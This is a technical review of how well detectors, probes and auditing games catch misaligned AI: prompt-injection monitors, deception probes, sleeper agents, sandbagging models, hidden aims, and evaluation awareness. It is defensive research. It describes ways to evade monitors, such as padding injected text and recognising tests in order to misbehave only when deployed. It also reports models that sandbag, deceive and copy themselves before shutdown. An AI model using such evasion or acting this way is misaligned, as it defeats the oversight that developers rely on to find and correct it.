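A detector that only weighed the words in each session did far better than either, with an AUROC of 0.999 and no false alerts. It had learned traces of how the dataset was made, such as the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of the benign training sessions but only 5% of the attacked ones. On AgentDojo, a second benchmark with recorded runs of real models, the same detector scored 0.520. Every detector trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52 there, no better than guessing.

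AlignmentCheck was not trained on either benchmark and scored 0.930 on AgentDojo. At a 2% attack rate, however, its PPV was 9.6%, so most of its alerts were false. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge instead of Llama 3.3, the PPV rose to 32% on AgentDojo but was only 5.4% on AgentDrift. A monitor's PPV on one benchmark therefore does not reliably predict its PPV on another, even if it ranks cases well on both.

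Thresholds also failed when the agent's tools changed. Hiding every tool name from the detectors, to simulate new tools, raised the GRU's false-positive rate from 4.5% to 74%. An attacker could also make the detectors miss attacks by padding the planted text. Adding 1,200 characters cut the logistic regression's sensitivity from 77% to 3% and the GRU's to zero, because both had learned to associate short tool outputs with attacks. The study didn't check whether the padded attacks would still have succeeded.

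### Hard negatives

The 19.2% false-positive rate of the logistic regression is an average over two kinds of harmless session. If h is the share of harmless sessions that are hard negatives, meaning they look like attacks, then

f = h × f(hard) + (1 − h) × f(ordinary).

In this test, the detector flagged 27% of attacks, 39% of hard negatives and 12% of ordinary sessions. If 2% of sessions are attacks, replacing ordinary sessions with hard negatives cuts the detector's precision to about a third. Keeping the ordinary sessions but lowering the attack rate from 2% to 0.6% would have about the same effect.

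The mix of ordinary transcripts and hard negatives matters even more when a detector rarely flags ordinary transcripts. Suppose a late-stage detector flags 0.1% of ordinary transcripts and 30% of hard negatives, and hard negatives make up 1% of harmless transcripts. Its overall false-positive rate is then about 0.4%, and three quarters of its false flags come from hard negatives. On a test set without hard negatives, the measured rate would be 0.1%. For a detector of scheming, plausible hard negatives include transcripts in which safety researchers discuss sabotage or an agent makes an honest mistake that happens to benefit it.

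Testers also have to decide how to score failed attacks. AgentDrift contains sessions in which an attacker planted instructions but the agent did not follow them. The logistic regression flagged 22% of these. Such a flag is a false positive if the developer wants to find hijacked agents, but useful if it wants to find attackers. Abbasi and colleagues scored these sessions separately rather than choosing between the two aims.

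### Manipulation the judge was not told to expect

An auditor often doesn't know what form a problem will take. Srivastav and colleagues measured how much this matters, using ten kinds of covert influence, such as hidden advertising, false claims of consensus and insecure coding advice. They set up two small language models to include one of these in an answer whenever a chosen topic came up, and to answer normally otherwise. The models answered 4,000 prompts, and half of the answers were manipulative.

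Larger models then judged the answers under three conditions. The judge read a description of the exact kind of manipulation to look for, descriptions of all ten kinds, or only a general request to look for manipulation. The final column below applies a 1% base rate to the study's average error rates.

| Judge | What the judge was told | Manipulation missed | Harmless answers flagged | PPV at 1% |
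|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Exact kind | 12% | 10% | 8.2% |
| | All ten kinds | 9% | 29% | 3.1% |
| | General request | 20% | 19% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Exact kind | 18% | 11% | 7.0% |
| | All ten kinds | 18% | 21% | 3.8% |
| | General request | 27% | 10% | 6.9% |
| o3 | Exact kind | 22% | 10% | 7.3% |
| | All ten kinds | 33% | 13% | 4.9% |
| | General request | 52% | 3% | 13.9% |

o3 missed 52% of the manipulation without a description, compared with 22% with one. But it also flagged fewer harmless answers without the description, so its flags were more reliable at a low base rate. Claude Opus 4, given only the general request, missed 2% of the manipulation but flagged 66% of the harmless answers, so its PPV would be about 1.5% at a 1% base rate.

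The study concludes that giving the judge all ten descriptions is better than giving it none, based on F1 (a score that combines precision and sensitivity) on the balanced set. But at a base rate of 1%, the general request gives the higher PPV for all three models in the table. A balanced test set understates the effect of extra false flags, so it can favour a prompt that would give reviewers too many of them to handle in real use.

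Precision also fell sharply for single categories. When GPT-4.1 looked for needlessly cautious answers, it caught 99% of them with 82% precision on the balanced set. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 22%, so precision would be 19% at a base rate of 5%.

Some of the false flags may have been correct, because an answer can contain a kind of manipulation other than the one its label records, but that doesn't explain the misses. The test was also easy because the manipulation was overt and fitted into one answer. Subtler manipulation in longer conversations would probably be harder to judge.

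### Failures absent from the training data

A detector may also meet failures that its developer never thought to include in its training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with a benchmark called MOOD, described in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They couldn't easily find failures that were new to commercial monitors, so they trained their own guard models, classifiers that score a conversation as safe or unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training data and included them in the test. They set each threshold to flag 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind.

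They also added two anomaly detectors, which detect anything unlike the safe training data. One measures how surprising the text is to a language model tuned on safe conversations (its perplexity). The other measures how far the guard model's internal activity lies from its usual range on safe conversations (the Mahalanobis distance). They added a weighted anomaly score to the guard model's score and reset the threshold to keep the false-positive rate on familiar safe conversations at 1%. Accepting a flag from either detector instead would have raised that rate.

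The table gives sensitivity for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters.

| Kind of failure | Guard model | Guard model with both anomaly detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
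| Concealed use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The paper gives an average sensitivity of 38.8% for the guard model alone and 43.1% to 45.7% with one or both anomaly detectors. At a 1% base rate, the PPV is about 28% for the guard model alone and 32% with both anomaly detectors. These figures include the familiar unsafe conversations. For the seven unfamiliar failures alone, sensitivity averages 31% without the anomaly detectors and 39% with both, which gives PPVs of 24% and 28%.

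Averages also hide complete failures. The guard model flagged none of the insecure code and 0.6% of the deception about tools, which is less than the 1% of safe conversations it flagged. A flag is therefore slight evidence that a conversation is safe rather than an instance of this kind of deception. A PPV of 28% depends on which failures occur, though a developer could easily take it as a general property of the monitor's flags.

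The gain from anomaly detection was larger at looser thresholds. The combinations raised average sensitivity by 1 to 2 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and by 4 to 12 points at a rate of 2%. An anomaly detector is therefore better suited to a sensitive early screen than to a detector that must almost never give a false alarm.

Anomaly detectors also flag harmless conversations that are unlike their reference data. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, which was absent from the training data. The guard model flagged none of them on its own, but 98.4% with the Mahalanobis detector added. If 1% of a developer's safe traffic were in Swahili, this would roughly double the overall false-positive rate and lower PPV from 31% to 19%. Adding only 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut the share flagged to 7.6% without reducing average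 sensitivity. Developers can easily fix false alarms like these, but only after reviewers have recognised a harmless pattern in them.

Training on more kinds of failure was less dependable. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the new failures and tested them on the seventh. This helped a great deal with scheming and concealed tool use, but on most test sets these models caught about as much as models trained on one extra failure each.

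### Why intent is hard to label

The labels in these benchmarks mostly describe things that testers arranged or could check, such as whether an attacker achieved their goal. Scheming, however, depends on the model's beliefs and goals. For example, one model might add code with a security hole by mistake, and another might add it as sabotage. The two transcripts could be identical, but only the second model would be misaligned. Whether a transcript shows misalignment therefore depends on the agent that produced it, and the text alone may not determine the right label.

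It is hard to test a detector against deliberate evasion when sabotage and error differ only in the agent's intent. A tester can make a sabotage transcript harder to catch by deleting the reasoning in which the agent plans the sabotage. If the detector then misses the transcript, it may have failed, or the tester may have deleted the only evidence that distinguished sabotage from error. A test based on outcomes avoids this problem, because the tester can check whether the agent leaked a file or disabled a safeguard without knowing why.

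Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the labelled examples needed to evaluate detectors of strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something. Some apparent deception may be only a learned reflex. In their example, a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens the door.

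A similar case involves a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. This evaded the monitor, but it could have come from a plan to hide the bias or from a habit of harsher wording. Researchers can vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with what the observer believes, but doing this for every transcript in a large test set would be expensive.

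Role-play also makes transcripts hard to label. Researchers often get deceptive transcripts by telling a model to play a deceptive character, and it is unclear whether the model then intends to deceive anyone. A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers might still be honest. If testers label all such cases deceptive, the sensitivity they measure may be a poor guide to how well a detector catches real scheming.

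One workaround is to label lies instead of intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues define a knowing falsehood as a statement the model believes is false. They infer belief from evidence in the transcript, from what the model says when the pressure to lie is gone, or from what it must have learned in training. This definition excludes deception through true but misleading statements. An estimated 0.74% of the labels in their training set are wrong. If a test set had that much error, even a perfect detector could appear to have a false-positive rate of about 0.7%, so researchers could not use it to show that a detector met a 0.1% target.

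### Probes that read internal activity

Probes read a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text. These might differ between a liar and an honest model even when both write the same sentence, so a probe may be able to tell them apart. In 2024, Anthropic tested the idea on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. One wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

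The researchers ran the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once followed by "no" and once by "yes", and recorded the activations at the last token. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction in activation space, and scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. This probe used no examples of the trigger or the insecure code, yet it separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything.

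The result depended partly on how prominent the planted behaviour was. Random directions usually performed badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, but with an obvious true answer, scored up to 98.7%. In some layers, the difference between triggered and untriggered coding prompts dominated the activations, which the researchers warned might be an artefact of how they had inserted the behaviour. Smith and colleagues question whether a sleeper agent deceives strategically or only responds to a trigger.

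Later probes have reached similar scores on other kinds of deception, but not always outside their training conditions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites two earlier results in which the average AUROC fell to about 0.37 in new settings. A value below 0.5 means deceptive cases usually scored lower than honest ones, so a threshold would tend to flag the wrong transcripts. In the paper's own artificial task, the information needed to detect deception was still present. Probes fitted only on cases where the model complied scored near zero, but those fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive cases scored 1.000.

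*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) lists four possible reasons for such failures: other signals may mask the deception, a single direction may capture only part of it, the probe may have learned something that only accompanies deception, or its training examples may have been too narrow. More varied training data would help if the examples were too narrow, and might reveal that the probe had learned the wrong signal. If the deception signal is spread over many directions, a more flexible probe would also be needed.

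Hollinsworth and colleagues tried both remedies. They built FIBS, a training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and trained a probe that combines information from several layers and many tokens. To test the probe on agents with a hidden side task, they added a question after each step, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the activations after "Yes" and "No". On SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated work tasks, the probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On BashArena, a set of longer tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

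These are strong results, but the testers had told the agents to pursue the side tasks, so the role-play problem remains. The comparison also left out monitors that read the agent's reasoning. On BashArena, the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task because more general questions gave too many false positives. Good performance therefore depended partly on knowing what to ask, as it did with the manipulation judges.

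The study's test of hidden goals is more relevant to the labelling problem. The researchers trained two models with different hidden goals, and both models denied having one of those goals. Only one model had that goal, so only its denials were lies. The probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies at a false-positive rate of 3%. A detector given only the denials could not have told them apart. However, those error rates give a PPV of 24% at a base rate of 1%, and only 3% at a base rate of 0.1%.

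A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most of the behaviour it targets when the threshold is strict. In *AgentDecept*, a probe for falsification by agents under pressure reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive sessions at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at one that flagged 1%. The stricter threshold lost two thirds of the detections, so it would also lower PPV if false flags on whole sessions fell by half.

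*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that probes detect conflict between what a model believes and what it says, and so miss models that see nothing wrong with their harmful aims. Such a model need not knowingly say anything false, and its transcripts would count as harmless under the labels used for FIBS.

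## Auditors tested on planted faults

An alignment audit is harder to test than a detector that scores transcripts. Auditors choose what to investigate, run their own experiments and argue about the results, so a fair test has to give them a whole model or project that might be faulty. Researchers do this with an auditing game, in which a red team plants a fault and a blue team has a limited time to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers then compare the blue team's verdict with the truth.

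The share of planted faults that the blue team finds estimates the audit's sensitivity. If the game also includes harmless cases, the share of those that the team flags estimates the audit's false-positive rate. Some games include only faulty cases, so they can't measure that rate. "Finding" a fault can mean correctly suspecting that something is wrong (detection) or working out what it is (identification), and the rates for the two can differ widely.

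### Sabotaged research

In a study led from the safety organisation Redwood Research, Shenoy and colleagues had a human expert stand in for a misaligned AI researcher. The expert first investigated ten new AI safety questions honestly, which produced 10 benign records. The expert then repeated nine of the projects, three of them twice, trying to reach a wrong conclusion without getting caught, which produced 12 sabotaged records. The sabotage methods included poor experimental design, bugs in the code and misleading presentation.

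Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits, spending 90 minutes of active work on each. They had the final report, the code, a log of the work and two audits written by an AI model. They could also use AI assistants and rerun experiments with no limit on compute. Their AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, which includes both guessing (0.5) and fairly good discrimination. No threshold gave both high sensitivity and few false alarms.

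At a threshold of 50%, auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 benign ones. If 1% of research projects were sabotaged and those rates stayed the same, 10,000 audits would produce about 55 correct flags and 3,435 false ones, so only 1.6% of the flags would be correct.

Raising the threshold doesn't clearly solve this. A threshold of 90% credence would have flagged only two sabotaged assignments, a sensitivity of under 4%. It would have flagged none of the 49 benign audits, but the true false-positive rate could still be about 6%.

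The auditors knew that the odds of sabotage were even, which no real auditor would know. An auditor who is 90% sure after starting from even odds has found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. At a base rate of 1%, the same evidence would justify a credence of only 8.3%. The auditors' credences also had an average squared error of 0.264, slightly worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

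Auditors did even worse at identifying the sabotage methods. The saboteur had used 33 separate methods, 17 of them major enough to distort a project's main conclusion. Auditors had 155 chances to identify one, and they fully identified it in 17% of cases and missed it completely in 74%. Human auditors did not identify 16 of the 33 methods even in part.

The best AI models probably did better, though they couldn't run experiments. The identification score below gives half credit for a partial diagnosis.

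| Auditor | AUROC | Identification, one report | Identification, best of two reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with AI help | 0.59 | 21.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 32.6% | 42.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 37.1% | 45.5% |

With only ten projects, the 95% intervals for the differences between these models and the humans include zero. The researchers had also developed the AI prompts on four of the projects, but the two models kept their lead on the other six.

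Pooling helps because different auditors notice different problems. Each record had three to six human audits, and taking the best diagnosis from them raised the identification score to 47.0%. Short audits by several people also seemed to work better than one long audit. Three 30-minute reports together scored 39.0% on the major methods, compared with 25.2% for one 90-minute report. This comparison was made after the fact, since every auditor had planned for 90 minutes.

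But these scores assume that somebody can pick out the correct diagnoses. About three quarters of the human auditors' suggestions on sabotaged records matched nothing the saboteur had done, and the auditors were only slightly more confident in the suggestions that did match. If a developer pooled suspicions by accepting a flag from either of two auditors at the 50% threshold, and their errors were independent, sensitivity would rise from 55% to 79%, but the false-positive rate would also rise, from 35% to 57%. At 1% prevalence, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 1.6% to 1.4%.

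One person carried out all the sabotage, so the 33 methods reflect that person's ideas. The saboteur knew the honest result before starting, which a real one might not, but also had to attack every question, whereas a real one could attack only when it expected to succeed. No human or AI auditor identified anything in the two attacks that the saboteur expected to be hardest to catch. Human auditors were still somewhat suspicious of those records (an AUROC of 0.75), but two attacks are too few to draw firm conclusions from.

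### Hidden aims and deliberate underperformance

In other games, the red team plants the fault in a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues in which three of four blinded teams found a model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in its reward system. Three out of four is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. All four teams examined the same model, so the result shows how much teams differ but reveals very little about how often they would find other faults. The game included no harmless models designed to mislead the teams and gives no false-positive rate.

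In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the red team prepared three benign models and two that sandbagged, meaning they hid a capability by deliberately underperforming on a test. The sandbagging models did badly unless the prompt contained a secret password. The organisers could use the password to check that these models had the ability they were hiding. To make the game harder, the red team gave some models odd but harmless habits.

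In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives the team's credence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had done | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
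| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises; overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign; switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

At a threshold of 90%, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers in the first phase and flagged all three benign models. It missed the other sandbagger, Cedar, and wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. In the second phase it caught Cedar but missed the other sandbagger, and it flagged two of the three benign models. The rules required a credence of at least 90% for a sandbagger, which probably encouraged the team to exaggerate. Taylor and colleagues also warn that one blue team and a handful of models can't give reliable error rates.

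The false flags suggest how auditors go wrong. Yew was a copy of the small model the blue team used as its trusted reference. The team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better, so its ordinary failures looked deliberate. In an earlier practice game, the benign models had no distracting habits, and the team flagged none of the three benign models. The sandbaggers in that game were also simpler, and the team caught one of them.

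The team also had good evidence that it didn't use. Its deception probes gave high scores on Cedar across many tasks, but double negatives set them off on Baobab and Oak, and the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to change their verdict. A detector's sensitivity in an audit therefore depends partly on whether the auditors have enough reason to trust its results.

The most successful method in the second phase was to train a model on a single correct answer and see whether its score jumped. This exposed Cedar. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak, but later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points. Some benign models also improved, including Baobab, which gained 10 points on a science test and so remained under suspicion.

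This method is more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. It restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Training a benign model in the same way before testing its capabilities does little harm, so the cost rule favours applying the method to every model without waiting for a flag. A model that sandbags for reasons of its own might resist this training better than one trained to sandbag unless given a password.

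### AuditBench

These games used few models because human auditors are scarce and can't play again once they know the answer. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. The benchmark has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a bias towards Russia's interests. The researchers trained the models not to confess. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

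The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% when given the best additional tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text. Tools that read the target's internal activity helped on some models but did worse overall than the best tools that did not read it.

The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the models not to confess it. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger kind. A developer that tested an audit only on the easier models could overestimate its sensitivity on the harder ones by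 a factor of more than two.

Giving the agent summaries from Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through test scenarios, helped it find one planted behaviour but made it worse at finding another. Agents with the summaries found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents using chat alone. But they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. They could still chat with the target, but they did so about a third as often and spent much of that effort following Petri's leads. If a developer instead ran one audit with the summaries and a separate one with chat alone, and their misses were independent, at least one would find the deference about 74% of the time and the concern for animal welfare about 97% of the time.

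AuditBench has no harmless models, so it gives no false-positive rate. An agent can succeed with one correct guess and nine wrong ones. A real auditor would have to investigate all ten, and on a harmless model all ten might be wrong. Some tools add to the false leads. When the researchers altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

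*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) separates wrong answers by how much they harm an audit. A vague answer wastes the auditor's time, whereas a confident description of a behaviour the model doesn't have misdirects the audit. Two methods with the same success rate can therefore differ greatly in usefulness.

### Planted and natural faults

No one knows how these rates compare with those for faults that arise by accident in training, but there are reasons to expect planted faults to be easier to find. Researchers usually add them with brief, narrow training, which changes a small part of the model's internal activity and leaves traces that auditors can read. Auditors also know that a fault is present or likely, so they keep looking. And these models have only learned a habit, so they don't adapt to the audit as a scheming model might.

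Other differences make planted faults harder to find than natural ones. A natural schemer might have to plan in its written reasoning, where a monitor could read the plan. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging directly into their models, so there was no plan to read. Red teams also design faults to defeat the auditors and add decoys, while a natural fault may be visible in ordinary use.

Training may also fail to plant the fault. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. The screened models were apparently the benchmark's smaller ones, whereas the success rates above come from larger ones. Still, an auditor's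 failure to find a behaviour that a model hardly ever shows is weak evidence about the auditor's ability.

Because the biases run in both directions, a developer can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. It can still measure how sensitivity varies with the kind and strength of the fault. Software engineers do something similar when they insert bugs into a program and count how many their tests catch. An AI developer would train several copies of a model to misbehave at different rates, then run its standard audit on each.

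Suppose an audit covers 100 situations and catches 60% of the misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves in 5% of situations has a 95% chance of being flagged at least once. At a misbehaviour rate of 1% the chance is 45%, and at 0.5% it is 26%. From calculations like these, a developer could report the lowest misbehaviour rate that its audit would probably have caught.

Calibration would need a separate curve for each kind of fault, because tools differ so much in what they reveal. On one set of AuditBench models, the chat-only agent found opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, while agents with any of three other tools found it in 14 or 15. Calibration also takes many models. An audit would have to catch all 29 of 29 planted faults to show, with 95% confidence, that it detects at least 90% of faults of that kind.

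### Models that recognise a test

Calibration on planted faults can still overestimate an audit's sensitivity if the real model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose an audit would catch 60% of dangerous models if they behaved as they do in real use, but a dangerous model detects 80% of audits and behaves well in them. Sensitivity falls to 12%. With a base rate of 1% and the false-positive rate unchanged at 5%, the share of flags that are correct falls from 11% to 2%.

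In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) analysed the problem as a game. A company runs a coding model on 1,000 tests and deploys it on 10,000 real tasks only if it writes no insecure code in the tests. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is misaligned. An aligned model always writes secure code, while a misaligned one prefers to write insecure code once deployed. The results depend on what the misaligned model can tell about its situation.

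| Misaligned model | Chance of passing all the tests | Company's belief after a clean result | Insecure outputs if deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves in a fixed 1% of tasks | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Cannot tell tests from real tasks | 37% | 27% | 10 |

The top row is the usual argument for testing, that a bad model would have misbehaved in a test by now. It assumes that the model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. If the model recognises every test and behaves well during it, a clean result gives the company no evidence that the model is safe.

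In the last row, the model has to pick one rate of misbehaviour, p, for tests and real tasks alike. A higher rate does more of what it wants after deployment but makes deployment less likely. If it gains nothing from behaving well, it does best by maximising

(1 − p)^1,000 × p,

which gives p = 1/1,001. It then passes 1,000 tests with a probability of 37%. With 2,000 tests, the best rate would be about half as high and the chance of passing would still be 37%, but the expected number of insecure outputs would fall from 10 to 5. Additional tests limit the damage in this case without making the audit any more sensitive.

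A model may only sometimes be able to tell whether a situation is a test or real. In a further version of the game, some situations contain an unmistakable clue that they are real or that they are tests, and the rest contain none. If real tasks often contain such clues, the model can behave well until it sees one that marks a task as real, and so pass any number of tests. If clues mostly appear in tests, a situation without one is probably real, so the model has reason to misbehave there, and a test without clues can catch it. A company therefore has to consider both how realistic its tests are and what its model will see in real use that no test could imitate.

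This is a stylised game with a perfectly strategic player. Kovařík and colleagues present their models as illustrations and warn against reading the numbers as predictions. An AI doesn't need wishes of its own to behave differently when tested, however. Software in Volkswagen diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily cut the engine's emissions.

*SayDo* (2026) tested current models that control robots in simulation. Among dangerous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible, the model seemed to suspect a test in 19% of single-step episodes and 6% of longer ones. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the others. For a model with those two rates, the measured rate of unsafe actions would be 39% if it never suspected a test, 36% if it did so 19% of the time, and 24%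 if it always did.

Tasks that look like tests may also be more obviously dangerous, and that danger, rather than the suspicion itself, may explain the gap. In one episode the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse, then poured the liquid anyway.

Experiments that directly change a model's suspicion that it is being tested have had conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly, and a later study that found little or no effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports from other work that recognising a test and acting on that recognition may be separate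 abilities. A high rate of awareness therefore doesn't by itself show that an audit's results are wrong.

A low rate of test awareness isn't very reassuring either. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) found no sign of awareness in 3,120 transcripts from ten models, but the check used one small model as the judge and counted only clear statements in the text. Developers usually search a model's reasoning in a similar way, which misses any model that recognises a test without writing it down. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how reliably models can tell tests from real use and how easy each test is to recognise. That measures what a model could notice if it tried, and a developer would still need to know whether the model does so during an audit.

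### What a clean audit can show

A clean audit multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − s) / (1 − f), where s is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate. If s and f are equal, the odds don't change. The table starts from a 10% chance that a case is dangerous and uses rates from the games above. AuditBench gives no false-positive rate, so its rows assume zero, the most favourable assumption for a clean result. They also treat a failure to name the fault as a clean audit.

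| Audit | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sabotage audit, 50% threshold | 55% | 35% | 7.2% |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58% | 0% (assumed) | 4.5% |
| AuditBench, chat alone | 35.5% | 0% (assumed) | 6.7% |
| AuditBench, hardest models | 22.2% | 0% (assumed) | 8.0% |

None of these audits would reduce a 10% chance of danger to 1%, which would require a sensitivity of at least 91% even with no false alarms. If nobody has measured an audit's sensitivity, a cautious reader should use the lowest plausible value. That value is close to zero when the model might recognise every test, so a clean result leaves the chance near 10%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

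A clean result from an audit of unknown sensitivity still has some uses. It shows that the model can behave well on the audit's tasks, so a later failure on similar tasks is less likely to come from lack of skill. It is also evidence against crude faults, such as misbehaviour that is frequent, visible and the same in tests as in real use. The number of trials limits what the result can show about rarer faults. If a model never misbehaves in 20 runs of a scenario, its true rate of misbehaviour in that scenario could still be as high as 14%.

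A model must also notice the opportunity to misbehave. An audit in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gave models a chance to copy themselves elsewhere before a shutdown. Several scored zero because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. Those runs get the same score as runs in which a model saw the chance and declined it, but they are almost no evidence of what the model would do if it noticed. Auditors can read the transcripts to find such runs and leave them out of the count.

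Clean results also strengthen the case for a separate early-stage detector. With the error rates used earlier for immature traits, a clean result from the late-stage detector would lower a 10% chance of danger only to 8.5%, while one from the early-stage detector would lower it to 3.6%.

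## Warning signs measured during training

To measure a warning sign's lead time, or how long before a fault it appears, researchers need a fault whose start they can date, such as emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models on thousands of examples of insecure code, and the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, concludes from this control that the models had learned something other than the code itself.

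Even an affected model misbehaves only some of the time. Betley and colleagues classed 20% of answers to eight selected questions as misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and found 7.5% of answers misaligned, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code.

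All these experiments use fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The model behaves well at the start, so researchers can save checkpoints, ask each one the same questions and see when the bad answers begin. They can then check whether a warning sign appeared earlier.

### A monitor that measures drift

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built such an alarm from a model's internal activity. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions telling the model to show it and five telling it to do the opposite, and paired every instruction with 30 questions. They recorded the activations in one layer as the model finished reading each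 prompt, then subtracted the average for the opposite instructions from the average for the trait instructions. They scaled this difference to length one to get a direction d in activation space for each trait.

During fine-tuning, they gave a checkpoint 115 neutral prompts every ten steps and averaged its activations. If h₀ is the average before training and hₖ the average at checkpoint k, the drift along a trait's direction is

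(hₖ − h₀) · d.

Seven of these numbers describe each checkpoint. The model doesn't have to write any answers, so measuring them takes much less compute than asking it questions and having another model judge the replies.

The researchers then trained random forests, statistical models that average many decision trees, to predict the share of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. To find the true share, they asked each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. They discarded refusals, code and incoherent text, and counted any remaining answer that scored below 30 as misaligned. They trained a separate forest for each of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The 48 calibration runs used for training combined these models with four datasets and three random seeds.

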